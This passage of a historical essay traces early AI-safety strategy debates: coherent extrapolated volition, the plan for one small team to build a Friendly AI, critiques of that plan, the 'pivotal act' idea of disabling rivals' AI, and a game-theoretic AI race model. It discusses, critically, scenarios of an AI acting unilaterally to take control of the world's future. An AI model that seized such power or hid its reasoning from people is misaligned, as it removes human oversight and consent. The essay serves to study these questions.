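6. It acts where the remaining wishes strongly agree. Preventing something takes less agreement than making it happen.

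A village of three can stand in for humanity. Ana and Ben want to drain the marsh and Chloe wants to keep it, so a vote held today would drain it. Ana blames the marsh for her children's fever, but the fever comes from the well. If she knew this, she would want a clean well and would not care about the marsh. Ben wants the marsh drained because Chloe loves it and he hates Chloe. But he believes hatred is a bad reason to do anything and hopes to outgrow it, so his wish to drain the marsh disappears when the AI models the man he would like to be. Chloe has thought only about the birds, but with a year to think, she would realise that she drinks from the well too and would want it clean.

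All three now want a clean well, so the AI cleans it. Chloe's strong objection is enough to protect the marsh, since nobody still wants it drained. If they also disagree about whether to build a school or a theatre, and more knowledge would not settle it, the AI leaves the decision to them.

The outcome in the village is good because one side of the quarrel rested on a mistake and a grudge that Ben disowned. If Ben and Ana both hated Chloe and, after long reflection, were glad they did, she might lose the marsh and much more.

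Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that the rules about agreement belonged to a possible future society and should not necessarily bind the AI at the start, because a procedure that requires compromise is hard to replace with a better one. He left both views in the text. The remaining proposal was an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure that would first find out whether humanity would want that procedure at all. If people would rather have a legislature, a constitution or a different AI, the system would rewrite itself or shut down. If their wishes were too chaotic to predict, it was supposed to fail visibly and harmlessly.

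He imagined the AI giving emergency first aid, then perhaps setting a few background rules that anyone could learn and that would work more like laws of nature than legislation. He did not want it to run people's lives. As people grew wiser, their actual votes would increasingly match their volitions, and direct voting could take over. On this account, ordinary politics was too dangerous for the transition but could return afterwards.

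Yudkowsky thought arguing about politics distracted from the technical work. He banned members of his mailing list from speculating about what coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would decide unless they had donated to the Singularity Institute. Ten dollars bought 48 hours of argument, and a thousand bought the right to argue until the Singularity.

### Who agreed to it?

Somebody still has to write the starting procedure, and the programmers might write their own opinions into it. Yudkowsky addressed this with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda programmers are about to build a superintelligence and are sincerely afraid of getting it wrong. You can't persuade them to adopt your values, but you might persuade them not to trust their own too much and to include everybody in the extrapolation. Yudkowsky said he should follow whatever advice he would give them.

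That is a good answer to the charge that CEV would impose Yudkowsky's own morality, and he held to it even when it was uncomfortable. When a correspondent worried that a majority might use the procedure to coerce a minority, Yudkowsky agreed that it might. Perhaps only 20% of people would care about kindness after extrapolation, and the other 80% would vote to shut them out, or to let anybody with enough computing power create people and torture them. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity would add a bill of rights itself in the next version.

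Yudkowsky's correspondent suggested letting each person's volition govern only that person. Yudkowsky replied that people could use a collective procedure to switch to an individual one, but could not switch back. An individual procedure would also permanently fix the programmers' definition of an individual, including whether infants and chimpanzees count. Many existing constitutions instead protect certain rights from ordinary majorities, but allow slow amendment in case the drafters were wrong.

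Consent is a harder problem. Nobody would vote on whether to start CEV, and the AI would act on what people would say under conditions that have never existed. Yudkowsky would not believe a human politician who claimed to follow Fred's true wishes while Fred protested, because people predict one another badly and love to interfere for other people's good. He thought a superintelligence needed different precautions. But if it made a mistake, Fred's protests would be the best available evidence of it. Yudkowsky was also inclined to think the AI should not argue with people or even show them its reasoning.

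Yudkowsky did consider a human check. A "Last Judge", chosen for being tolerant and broad-minded, would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. But he worried that this would give the past a veto over the future. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have been horrified by interracial marriage, and any good future is bound to contain something that would horrify people today.

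Yudkowsky would let the programmers switch off a running CEV but not steer it. He allowed them about three attempts at a procedure, because with more they would be picking the result they liked. Choosing between three options gives them log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits, of influence over the future. But they also choose the judge and decide when to begin. CEV limits how the programmers can use their power without explaining why they should have it.

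If Hibbard was right, the owners of the largest computers, rather than the programmers, would choose the AI's values. He also found a gap in the 2001 design that would help those owners. An AI could superpose human minds only after learning an enormous amount about humans, and *Creating Friendly AI* left the programmers to guide its learning until then. Whoever employed them could therefore decide what the young AI valued. Yudkowsky conceded that the theory was unfinished until it specified how to teach the AI. In the meantime, he said, a young AI should stay out of the real world and, if it had to act, might as well do what its programmers told it.

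CEV has the same gap, because the AI must be very capable before it can extrapolate anyone's volition. Later advice was more cautious about attempting it. The Arbital article *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes it as a goal for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on complicated targets.

The design has no defence against a company that knows how to build a Friendly AI but prefers an obedient one. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone capable of learning to build one would use that knowledge for something "so small and mean" as profit or military power. By 2003 he no longer thought that intelligence would make a machine good, but he expected a deep enough understanding of AI to make its builders fair, because they would also understand the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the dilemma, two people each do better by betraying the other, whatever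 the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. He thought that people who truly understood this could find a way to cooperate in almost any real situation. However, governments that understand the dilemma still send inspectors to check one another's weapons.

By 2004 Yudkowsky was less certain. He asked his readers to filter out every project whose leaders simply wanted to rule the world, and every project that lacked the moral caution to suspect its own mistakes. He then asked whether the remaining projects would have anything to fight over, and wrote that he didn't know, though he thought they could agree not to care. He did not say who would do the filtering, which in the real world is a job for governments.

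## Why was one small team expected to do it?

Yudkowsky did not say who would filter out the reckless projects, partly because he had once expected a careful project to beat them. In 2001 he thought that making an AI friendly would add little to the work of building one, and that waiting would not make it easier. If he was right, a careful team could take precautions and still finish first.

### A tenth of the work

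The last chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* begins by discussing the order in which new technologies should arrive. Yudkowsky wanted AI to come before nanotechnology because AI was the only one that people could give a conscience. He argued that success with AI would reduce the danger from nanotechnology more than success with nanotechnology would reduce the danger from AI. He also believed AI was the safer of the two, but considered that irrelevant to which should come first.

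Yudkowsky then estimated how much work friendliness would add. He expected that even a project racing for the Singularity would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on friendliness as on the rest of the AI. If a team needed 100 programmer-years to build an AI and 10 more to make it friendly, a rival that skipped the friendliness work would save about 9% of the total. Yudkowsky thought differences in funding and talent would matter much more than that. But the estimate was a prediction from his own theory, and nobody had built an AI, friendly or not, to check it against.

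He also argued against waiting. In 2001 the intelligence needed to build an AI was far above human ability, but he expected it to fall as computers improved, and the first AI would arrive when it fell to the level of the most able project. The intelligence needed to work out a theory of friendliness would not fall, because friendliness depends more on understanding than on computing power. If AI arrived as early as possible, the cleverest people in the field would build it. Each year of delay would let less able teams build one, without making friendliness any easier.

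This is a good argument against letting chips improve while safety research waits. It doesn't apply to a pause that also holds back chips, or to one in which safety researchers keep working while everybody else stops. Yudkowsky thought a public backlash would hardly slow progress in chips, so he did not consider such a pause a real option.

Yudkowsky's estimate also assumed that computing power would be sufficient but not overabundant. With a single computer a thousand times as powerful as a human brain, programmers could use directed evolution, which generates many variants of a program, keeps those that do best and varies them again. He thought friendliness was harder to achieve this way. Evolution would also do the rest of the work so quickly that friendliness would take up most of the programmers' time, and any project that skipped it would finish first. In that case, he wrote, humanity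 might survive ten leading projects, "but not a hundred".

The number of projects matters because a single one that skips friendliness is enough to cause disaster. If each project independently has a 5% chance of skipping it, the chance that none does is about 60% with ten projects and about 0.6% with a hundred. Ten projects would also be few enough for a government to inspect, but Yudkowsky hoped instead that all competent researchers would already accept the need for friendliness.

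Competition limited how cautious even a careful project could be. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted AIs to have a "controlled ascent", in which an AI about to take off would wait for its programmers to catch up. In his example, an AI normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself a day. If 50,000 accumulate without the programmers' approval, it stops improving and calls them, and at 51,000 it saves its state and shuts down. But the pause had to be short compared with the project's lead, or a careless rival would overtake it.

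The public might not hear about any of this. Yudkowsky thought the news could cause a "global apocalyptic panic" unless people had become used to the idea of a Singularity. He wanted any project in the middle of a hard takeoff to call the Singularity Institute's "Friendship Evangelist", who should then tell nobody else, not even Yudkowsky.

### Unanimous, majoritarian and local

Yudkowsky (2008) made a more general case for small teams in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter he had drafted by 2006 for a book on global catastrophes. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. A unanimous strategy fails if even one person or small group defects. A majoritarian strategy needs most of a large group, such as a country's voters or the world's governments, to act in a certain way. A local strategy needs only enough talent, money and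 determination for one particular task.

He dismissed unanimous strategies as unworkable. He wrote that majoritarian strategies sometimes succeed, but they take decades and a good deal of luck, and he warned that history books mostly record the movements that had an impact. He thought local strategies were usually the most plausible, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but vastly easier than pushing through a global political change.

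This argument compares the difficulty of funding a team with the difficulty of securing a treaty, but funding is only the team's first step. A team with a hundred million dollars would still have to solve friendliness before anyone else built a powerful AI, and Yudkowsky himself called the technical challenge extremely difficult. If the team had a 90% chance of raising the money and a 2% chance of succeeding once it had it, the plan would have a 1.8% chance of success. A treaty with a 3% chance would be the better bet, even if it looked much harder at the outset.

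Yudkowsky sorted strategies for technology the same way. Speeding up a good technology is a local strategy, slowing down a dangerous one is majoritarian, and halting one usually requires unanimity. By this reasoning, most of what governments could do to restrain AI was difficult or impossible. But the right strategy also depended on what a single AI could do, and he considered four cases.

| What AIs can do | Strategy that follows |
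|---|---|
| No single AI can cause a global catastrophe, and a majority of Friendly AIs can protect people from the rest. | Majoritarian: make sure most AIs are Friendly. |
| No single AI can cause a global catastrophe, and one Friendly AI, with the help of human institutions, can hold off any number of unfriendly ones. | Local and easy: build one Friendly AI and give it power that people can take back. |
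| The first AI to pass some threshold of intelligence decides the outcome for everybody. | Local and extremely hard: make the first one Friendly. |
| One AI can destroy humanity, and no Friendly AI can stop people from building more. | Unanimous, and therefore hopeless. |

Yudkowsky thought the third case was the most likely. He did not oppose legislation in the first case. A law might require researchers to report how they were keeping their AIs friendly, or punish those whose AIs caused damage. It would not prevent every mistake, but it might prevent enough of them if no single mistake could be fatal.

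He also thought that preparing for the third case was prudent, because a plan designed for slowly improving AIs would fail catastrophically if one AI suddenly jumped ahead. If people prepared for a jump that never came, they could switch to making most AIs friendly, and their technical work would still be useful. This is a good reason to do the technical research, but it doesn't justify neglecting politics in the meantime. By his own account, a majoritarian strategy takes decades, so nobody could switch to one at the last minute.

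Yudkowsky treated the power of a lone defector as a natural fact that human decisions could not change. That may be true of what a superintelligence could do once it existed, but governments can influence how many people are able to build one, for example through chip controls like Hibbard's. If only a dozen organisations have the means, a halt needs the agreement of only the few governments that can control them.

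Another local strategy was to make humans more intelligent and let them solve the problem. Yudkowsky had considered this at the start of his career and rejected it, mainly because he expected it to take too long. He compared it to enlarging a bird to the size of a 747, when building the aeroplane would be easier. He wasn't very confident about this, and wrote that he might switch jobs if somebody found an easier and safer technique. But he refused to stop working on Friendly AI while he waited for one.

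### Could a careful team come first?

The third case in the table requires the careful team to win. Shane Legg, an AI researcher who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, thought it would lose. In a 2008 comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he warned that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI. He also thought it was risky to work on friendliness first, since anyone who tried to solve it without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important.

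Yudkowsky replied that research on Friendly AI was AI research that ruled out unstable designs, and that friendliness could not be added to a finished AI as a separate module. He had already worked out a handful of basic problems that he thought would be fatal if left unsolved, and other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even those. He thought researchers had to forget about rivals and time pressure to see what the problem required.

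Legg answered that this did not change his point. He argued that the institute was one small group among many, trying to solve a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. It was unlikely to succeed first, and if it didn't, its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity. One commenter replied that in that case "we're all doomed". Another, Vladimir Nesov, argued that speed is worthless to a team that does not know its plan would lead to a good outcome.

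Nesov and Legg were both right. By 2008 Yudkowsky had given up the estimate that had made the plan look easy, since a team that must stop until it is sure cannot count on losing only 9% of its time. But the local strategy still depended on the team building AI first.

Some teams might respond to this problem by cutting back on safety, on the grounds that a more reckless rival would otherwise win. Carl Shulman, a researcher in the same circle, thought this reasoning was valid in principle but went wrong when people applied it in a biased way.

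Some invented numbers show how easily that happens. Suppose a careful team has a 20% chance of finishing first, and its AI would have a 50% chance of being safe. If it loses, the winner's AI has a 5% chance of being safe. The chance of a good outcome is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14%. By cutting corners, the team could double its chance of winning to 40% but reduce its own AI's chance of being safe to 30%. The chance of a good outcome is then 15%, so cutting corners helps slightly. But if the rivals' AI has a 15% chance of being safe, cutting corners lowers the chance of a good outcome from 22% to 21%. The decision depends on how safe the team thinks its rivals' AI would be, and people racing against each other are poor judges of that. If two careful teams each think the other is reckless, both may cut corners.

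### "Someone is us"

Legg's doubts did not change the institute's ambition. In a video from around 2011, Yudkowsky described his job as working out how to build a Friendly AI and then building one. He said somebody had to do it, and that "someone" was the Singularity Institute. He meant what people later called a sovereign AI, a superintelligence that acts autonomously for humanity's good.

The next major critic was Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors. In May 2012 he published a long critique of the institute on LessWrong and declined to recommend it. He thought an AI designed to pursue a "Friendly" goal on its own would be extremely dangerous, even if brilliant people had concluded that their theory was sound. They would be relying on a complicated, untested argument, and a single error in it could be fatal.

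Karnofsky preferred what he called a tool AI, which would recommend an action and let people decide whether to take it, as Google Maps does when it shows a driver the best route. He suggested that a very powerful AI could work this way, and that people might use such tools to make later AIs safer. This would weaken the case for a small team, since the world would not have to get everything right on the first attempt.

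Yudkowsky answered the following month that a tool is safe only as long as people can judge its advice. A driver can see when a route leads into a lake, but if a superintelligent planner proposes a drug or a machine that no human understands, people may cause a disaster by following the plan. The objection has some force, but it applies to the most powerful tools. Weaker ones might still help people check the work of stronger ones.

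MIRI softened its official ambition the following year. In early 2013, Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then its executive director, agreed on a compromise mission statement, under which the institute would do research, raise awareness, give advice and, "as necessary", build a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals. Muehlhauser hoped MIRI or an equivalent group would not need to build the AI, but he wanted to keep the possibility open. In June he wrote that Yudkowsky usually still talked about MIRI or a "functional equivalent" building it.

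Karnofsky raised the matter again in October. In *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a transcript published by Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation he went on to lead, he asked whether MIRI should be thinking mainly about building its own Friendly AI or about producing research that anyone could use. Yudkowsky had never had much hope of persuading an unrelated AI project thirty years later to adopt MIRI's results. He expected the AI to come from a project that had taken the danger seriously from the beginning, though he did not insist that it come from "MIRI's basement".

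### Who would check the proof?

Wei Dai, a cryptographer and longtime participant in these discussions, had opposed the plan since 2004, when he suggested that the institute put more effort into publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying how to make people more intelligent. In August 2013 he published *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, which questioned whether a small team could ever know that its design was safe.

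Dai was responding to Shulman, who had argued that a small team has an advantage because it can set a very high standard of proof and abandon any design that fails to meet it. Dai pointed out that a Friendly AI would have to make philosophical assumptions, such as what a person is, what makes a decision rational and what it means for people to have thought about something for longer. Some of these assumptions might govern the world for ever. Philosophers have solved almost none of their major problems to one another's satisfaction, so Dai did not see how a small team could be sure of its answers to several of them at once.

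A commenter objected that this was a selection effect, because people stop calling a problem philosophical once somebody solves it. Questions about the planets and living things used to belong to philosophy. Dai replied that those had turned out to be the easier questions, the ones where people could check a proposed answer by experiment or mathematical proof. He did not think the questions Friendly AI raised were of that kind.

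Yudkowsky thought the true answers would be short, perhaps a page or less, once somebody had cleared up the confusion. He also saw no reason to count himself among the philosophers who had failed, since he didn't think or work as they did. Dai answered that a short solution can still be very hard to find. For example, a famous open question in computer science is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The answer is either yes or no, but nobody has been able to prove which.

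Dai was afraid that Yudkowsky would get the answers wrong while believing they were right, not that he would fail and waste his donors' money. His examples were Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction, which are mathematical accounts of how to choose and how to predict. Both had once looked complete, but their inventors had missed problems that others later found.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disagreed with both men, doubted that anyone had to solve these problems before building a human-level AI. He suggested that an AI could aim at whatever its owners would want if they had thought for longer, or leave them in control while they kept thinking. He argued that there are usually many ways to reach a goal, and that it would be surprising if all of them required solving the same problems.

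Dai feared that such careful builders would be outcompeted. While they worked on keeping control of each new kind of AI, people with short-term aims or very simple values would already be using it, and would end up owning most of the future. He thought only a singleton, in Bostrom's sense, could prevent this. Christiano agreed that a singleton could help by blocking dangerous technologies, but did not accept that it was the only solution.

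Dai criticised MIRI's plan to build a singleton, although he believed the world needed one. He wanted to delay AI until people were wise enough to create a singleton safely. In the same discussion, a commenter mentioned proposals for regulating AI but thought MIRI was better suited to technical research. Dai said he would be happy to see MIRI push for regulation. He also argued that MIRI's mathematical work could do harm by bringing powerful AI closer, though another commenter thought the work was more relevant to keeping an AI's goals stable than to making it more intelligent.

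### From a ruler to a single task

MIRI later chose a more modest kind of AI, a task AI, which is a powerful system that carries out only one limited job. Unlike a sovereign AI, it wouldn't need a good account of what humanity wants, just as a plumber can mend a leak without knowing how the family wants to live. Its builders could therefore put off most of the philosophical questions that worried Dai, though they would still have to specify the job correctly and stop the AI from doing damage along the way.

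The date of the change is uncertain. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* distinguished in 2014 between sovereigns and "genies", which carry out one command at a time. Yudkowsky's Arbital article on task-directed AI dates from June 2015, and one member of the community remembers a deliberate switch at MIRI around 2016. The change therefore probably happened in 2014 or 2015 and became the institute's settled plan somewhat later. MIRI described it to donors in a strategy post at the end of 2017, which worked backwards from a good long-term future. In chronological order, the steps were:

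1. A project with good security and a commitment to the common good builds a "minimal aligned AGI", an AI with only the abilities it needs for the next step.
2. The project uses it on limited tasks to develop some powerful new technology.
3. The technology ends the "acute risk period", the time during which somebody's AI could cause human extinction.
4. Humanity has a stable period in which to decide what it wants to do next.

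A pivotal act is a single large action that ends the acute risk period by stopping anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's examples included preventing hostile superintelligences from appearing for a while, and using AI to copy human researchers into computers, where they could work much faster. He also used "burn all the GPUs" (GPUs are the chips companies use to train AI) as a stand-in for an actual plan he did not want to discuss publicly.

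A pivotal act is what the 2008 chapter calls a local strategy. Unlike a treaty, which fails if too many people refuse to go along with it, a pivotal act works whether or not others agree, because it changes what they are able to do. A team that could carry one out would not need the support of voters, legislatures or foreign governments, and asking them beforehand would give them a chance to stop it.

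The task AI made the engineering easier, but it gave the humans in charge much more power. A sovereign was supposed to treat everyone fairly whatever its programmers thought, while a task AI does what its operators tell it. That is close to the obedient machine that Hibbard feared corporations and governments would build. The outcome would depend on the operators' good intentions and on their willingness to give up their power when the stable period began.

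### Objections to the pivotal act

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley who had worked at MIRI, argued in April 2022 that merely intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm. If an AI company plans to build a superintelligence and use it to shut down its competitors by force, the competitors have good reason to fear it and race against it, and governments have good reason to intervene. Critch also thought the plan would be bad for the company, because its staff would have to become comfortable with imposing their will on the rest of the world.

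He accepted that humanity might need a pivotal outcome, meaning a world in which nobody builds a catastrophic AI. But he thought it was a mistake to infer that one group had to bring it about with one act. In a second post that June, he proposed the term "pivotal process" for a change that many people and institutions bring about together. For example, AI developers could help demonstrate the danger, and governments could then regulate the technology.

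That same month, Yudkowsky argued that somebody had to carry out a pivotal act, because the means to build AI were spreading and other groups would soon catch up with the leader. But he no longer saw a realistic way to do it. Critch's criticism applies even if the act is impossible, since a company can frighten its rivals with a plan that would never work.

In 2025 Dai returned to his old argument, saying that MIRI's plan had been bad even given what people knew at the time. Cryptographers publish security proofs for thousands of experts to attack, and still discover years later that some rested on a false assumption. A small team working quickly and in secret would have had far less help in finding its mistakes. Dai asked who would have caught Yudkowsky's errors if he was the only philosopher on the team. He thought it was lucky that MIRI's ideas had fallen well short, because if they had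 nearly worked, MIRI itself might have destroyed the world. He also blamed the plan for making it harder to win support for early calls for a pause.

One respondent answered that the faults Dai listed were real but unavoidable. An international project run by democracies, they argued, would also miss hidden problems, put a few people within reach of enormous power, and have to settle on some theory of ethics. If it waited for the whole world to agree, somebody else would build the AI in the meantime. Another respondent said that nobody should build such an AI, but that if somebody was going to anyway, a team that had checked its solution several times should perhaps go first. Dai replied that people tend to think themselves careful and others reckless, so such a rule would encourage nearly everyone to go ahead.

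His simpler objection to burning all the GPUs was that the race would start again the next day, with everyone building new ones. To prevent that, the team would have to watch the world's chip factories for years and intervene whenever somebody broke the rules. In 2003, Hibbard had wanted to give much the same job to an international inspectorate.

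## What policy work was done before 2015, and why so little?

Hibbard's emails did not start a research programme. Between 2000 and 2014 the community produced only a handful of works on what governments might do about advanced AI, nearly all from 2009 or later. Several, including some from Yudkowsky's own institute, were more hopeful about policy than he had been in 2001.

### The case for an AI treaty

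In the institute's short public introduction to the subject, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) dealt with regulation in a few lines. They mentioned Joy's call for global restrictions but argued that a restrictive treaty would be "difficult to enforce", because AI would offer competitive advantages and, if well designed, could help to eradicate diseases and reduce the danger from nuclear weapons. They therefore made Friendly AI the institute's main approach.

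This is milder than what Yudkowsky had written in 2001, when he thought relinquishment practically impossible. Many laws are hard to enforce but still change what most people do, though one successful violation matters much more with superintelligence than with income tax. Yudkowsky and his colleagues also hoped to encourage research on international cooperation and on avoiding an arms race that the least careful competitor might win. They cited only one work on such races, a paper Shulman had presented at a conference in Spain the year before.

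Supporters of the Singularity usually answered calls for regulation by arguing that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, and some cited the spread of nuclear weapons as proof. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions*, Shulman (2009) examined how far the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. An "intelligence explosion" is the runaway self-improvement that the singularitarians expected to cause a hard takeoff.

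Two years later, Shulman and Armstrong (2011) set out the differences in more detail. A small lead might matter far more with AI than with nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers tested their weapons in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and the United States did not use its four-year monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union. But if AI greatly speeds up research, a country that is a few months ahead might soon be many generations of technology ahead, which could be enough to disarm a nuclear-armed rival safely.

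Building an AI might also be dangerous in itself. Manhattan Project scientists considered whether a nuclear test might set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere and kill everybody, but their calculations suggested that this was extremely improbable. Shulman and Armstrong thought an AI disaster was much more likely. The winner of a race to build AI would get most of the benefits, while everybody would share the risk, so each country would be tempted to take more risk than was good for them all.

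Every state would therefore gain more from controlling AI than it had gained from controlling nuclear weapons. But inspection would be harder, as Joy had also expected. Shulman and Armstrong thought AI required only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to monitor both throughout each country. Punishment would be harder too, because a country that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might become too strong to punish.

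They doubted that countries would accept an outright ban without strong evidence of very high risk in the near future. They thought an agreement that slowed the race, required more safety work and shared the benefits was more promising. They also suggested that the first powerful AI systems, if they did not cause a catastrophe, might give some countries a decisive advantage, which those countries could use to enforce safety rules on everyone else. This last idea is closer to MIRI's later idea of a pivotal act than to a treaty.

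### A race in small numbers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented a mathematical model of several teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

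The number *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When it is large, a team gains little by cutting corners on safety. The enmity between teams, *e*, measures how much they mind losing to one another, and in the model it is the same for every team. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. If *e* is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

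Suppose five teams are racing, *µ* is 2, *e* is 1, and nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All five begin with a safety level of 0.8. If one team drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by 0.01 ÷ 2, or half a percentage point. Winning at this level of safety is worth 0.8, so the team gains 0.004. But if it wins, which happens one time in five, its AI is one percentage point more likely to cause a disaster. The team loses 0.002 from this added risk, so cutting safety leaves it better off.

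The other teams make the same calculation, and all of them keep cutting until safety reaches 0.4. There, the gain and the loss from cutting further are both 0.002. This is a Nash equilibrium, because no team can do better by changing course alone. The probability of disaster is 60%, although every team would prefer to build a safe AI. With only two teams, each wins half the time and so bears more of the loss from its own recklessness. Even at full safety, the gain from cutting corners only equals the loss, so neither team has a reason to start.

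The race becomes more dangerous when teams know each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2, and each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, which runs from 0 to 1. If the stronger team chooses full safety, it scores 0.5, and the weaker team can win by choosing a safety level of 0.69 and scoring 0.51. To prevent this, the stronger team has to lower its safety to 0.3, the size of its lead, so that the weaker team could catch up only by giving up safety altogether. The stronger team then wins, with a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could have chosen full safety and still won.

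These are the average risks of disaster that the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give when *µ* is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

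More teams usually mean more danger, but extra teams can reduce it if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *µ* at 10 and *e* at 1, the risk is about 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety here, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested that teams could merge, share discoveries, build trust or agree to be safer than they would be in equilibrium. They also suggested that funders could favour research in which recklessness gains little. They thought it might help for teams to keep their progress secret when enmity is high, though secrecy would make trust harder to build.

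That last lesson is awkward for arms control, which depends on countries knowing what their rivals are doing. But a treaty mostly requires knowing whether rivals' projects are safe, and the model deals with knowledge of their capability. An inspector might be able to hold an agreement together by confirming that a project was taking precautions without revealing how far it had got. The model does not include inspectors or governments, so it cannot show whether this would work.

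### Regulation on other people's lists

Muehlhauser gave governments a small place in the strategy series he began on LessWrong in 2012. *AI Risk and Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) listed 25 example questions for the series and its readers. One was how to reduce the risk of an AI arms race, another was how AI safety researchers should deal with governments and corporations, and a third was whether the research could be done on a seastead, a settlement floating in the ocean. Most of the others were about forecasting, recruitment, fundraising and the design of AI.

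A commenter with ties to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), where Bostrom worked, went through the whole list. He thought that trying to stop people from building dangerous AIs was unlikely to work, but that a company might accept help in making its AI safer. Safety researchers, he argued, were not yet in a position to be choosy about how they dealt with governments and companies, and should persuade both to take the danger seriously and give away any information that might help. He also suggested that AI companies could own shares in one another, which would give each of them less reason to race.

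Another participant worried that companies might feel they had dealt with the problem once they had followed safety guidelines, which would make it harder to argue against building such an AI at all. The commenter answered that, in his experience, getting AI researchers to admit there might be a safety problem was more than 90% of the battle.

The survey of proposals most favorable to regulation was *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, by Kaj Sotala, who worked with MIRI, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. MIRI published a version in 2013, and a physics journal published it at the end of 2014. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) named regulation among the five most promising measures for the medium term, along with merging people with machines, confining an AI, building AIs that only answer questions, and giving AIs deliberate motivational weaknesses. For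 the long term, they preferred two ways of designing the AI itself, so they saw regulation as a way to get through the early years.

They also thought people often forgot that making some AIs safe isn't enough. A complete plan needs a way to ensure that nearly all of them are safe, or to stop the rest from doing much damage. A good theory of friendliness does neither unless other people use it, which is why Yudkowsky's plan needed the first Friendly AI to enforce the peace.

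Goertzel, who with Pitt had doubted that nations could enforce a ban, considered giving the job to a machine. In a 2012 article in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, he asked whether humanity should build "a global AI nanny" to delay the Singularity until people understood it better. Like the regulators, he wanted to slow things down, but he did not rely on governments to do it. Somebody would still have to build a powerful AI and make it behave as intended, so the nanny could postpone only part of the alignment problem.

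Brian Tomasik, a writer in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money, expected governments to build advanced AI. In *International cooperation vs. AI arms race* (2013), he thought it unlikely that the US military would leave such a project to Google or Goldman Sachs. Conflict between countries could then make the builders hasty and hostile. He recommended stronger international institutions, better treaties and verification, and research into how arms races start. He also wanted to reduce nationalism, since Americans and Chinese people who did not care which country won would have no reason to race.

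James Miller, who had written a book about the Singularity, was less hopeful. In the discussion below the essay, he quoted a scenario from the book in which an American president considers letting the US and China monitor each other's AI projects. The president gives up the idea because each side could show the other a fake project and keep the real one secret. China's real project employs only twenty programmers, who, like Yudkowsky's lone hacker, could stay hidden only if a powerful AI needed little computing power.

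Even Tomasik suspected that research like MIRI's did more good than work on international cooperation, which he recommended mainly to donors who did not want to fund MIRI.

### Explanations for the neglect

MIRI's *2013 in review strategic and expository research* (2014) lists 51 papers, chapters, articles and interviews. Only one title, "How well will policy-makers handle AGI? (initial findings)", mentions policy-makers. A few others, including the race model and the survey, dealt partly with policy, and Sotala contributed a short history of scientists with ethical concerns about their work. MIRI later commissioned case studies of two episodes in which scientists acted before legislators. The physicist Leo Szilard tried to keep early work on nuclear chain reactions secret, and biologists at the 1975 Asilomar conference agreed on precautions for genetic engineering.

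The explanation with the clearest support is that people believed regulation was futile. Yudkowsky and colleagues gave this as a reason for their strategy in 2010. In the 2013 conversation that Open Philanthropy published, Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem on its own and that he did not expect this to change, "so our mission: just go do it". The critics in the room did not press him on this at the outset. Karnofsky's three main questions were about who should build the AI, whether the technical work would be useful and which people MIRI should attract, and none was about governments.

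MIRI had hardly tested its belief about whether governments could do the job. Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, said the article on policy-makers was partly meant to test MIRI's assumptions, but was only a small step towards a good test. MIRI's longer articles typically took between 10 and 60 hours, so even at the top of that range, this one would have taken about a week and a half of one person's time.

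But not everyone at MIRI thought the question was closed. Shulman, a staff member, was due to spend nearly all of 2013 on strategic research, the study of how AI might develop and what people could do about it. A shared belief that regulation would fail explains why the institute did not campaign for laws, but it explains less well why so little of its strategic research was about governments, since a person who expects regulation to fail can still study how it would fail.

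Lack of money is a weaker explanation. In June 2014, MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) set an ambitious target of raising $1.7 million that year. A fundraising event in May had brought in about $171,000, including prizes and matching funds, and the institute did not expect to win much in grants. It could not have paid for serious lobbying in several capitals, but policy research was cheap. The race model runs to eight pages, and a small mathematics workshop cost MIRI about $5,000. The small budget limited all of MIRI's work, but it did not determine how the institute divided the money.

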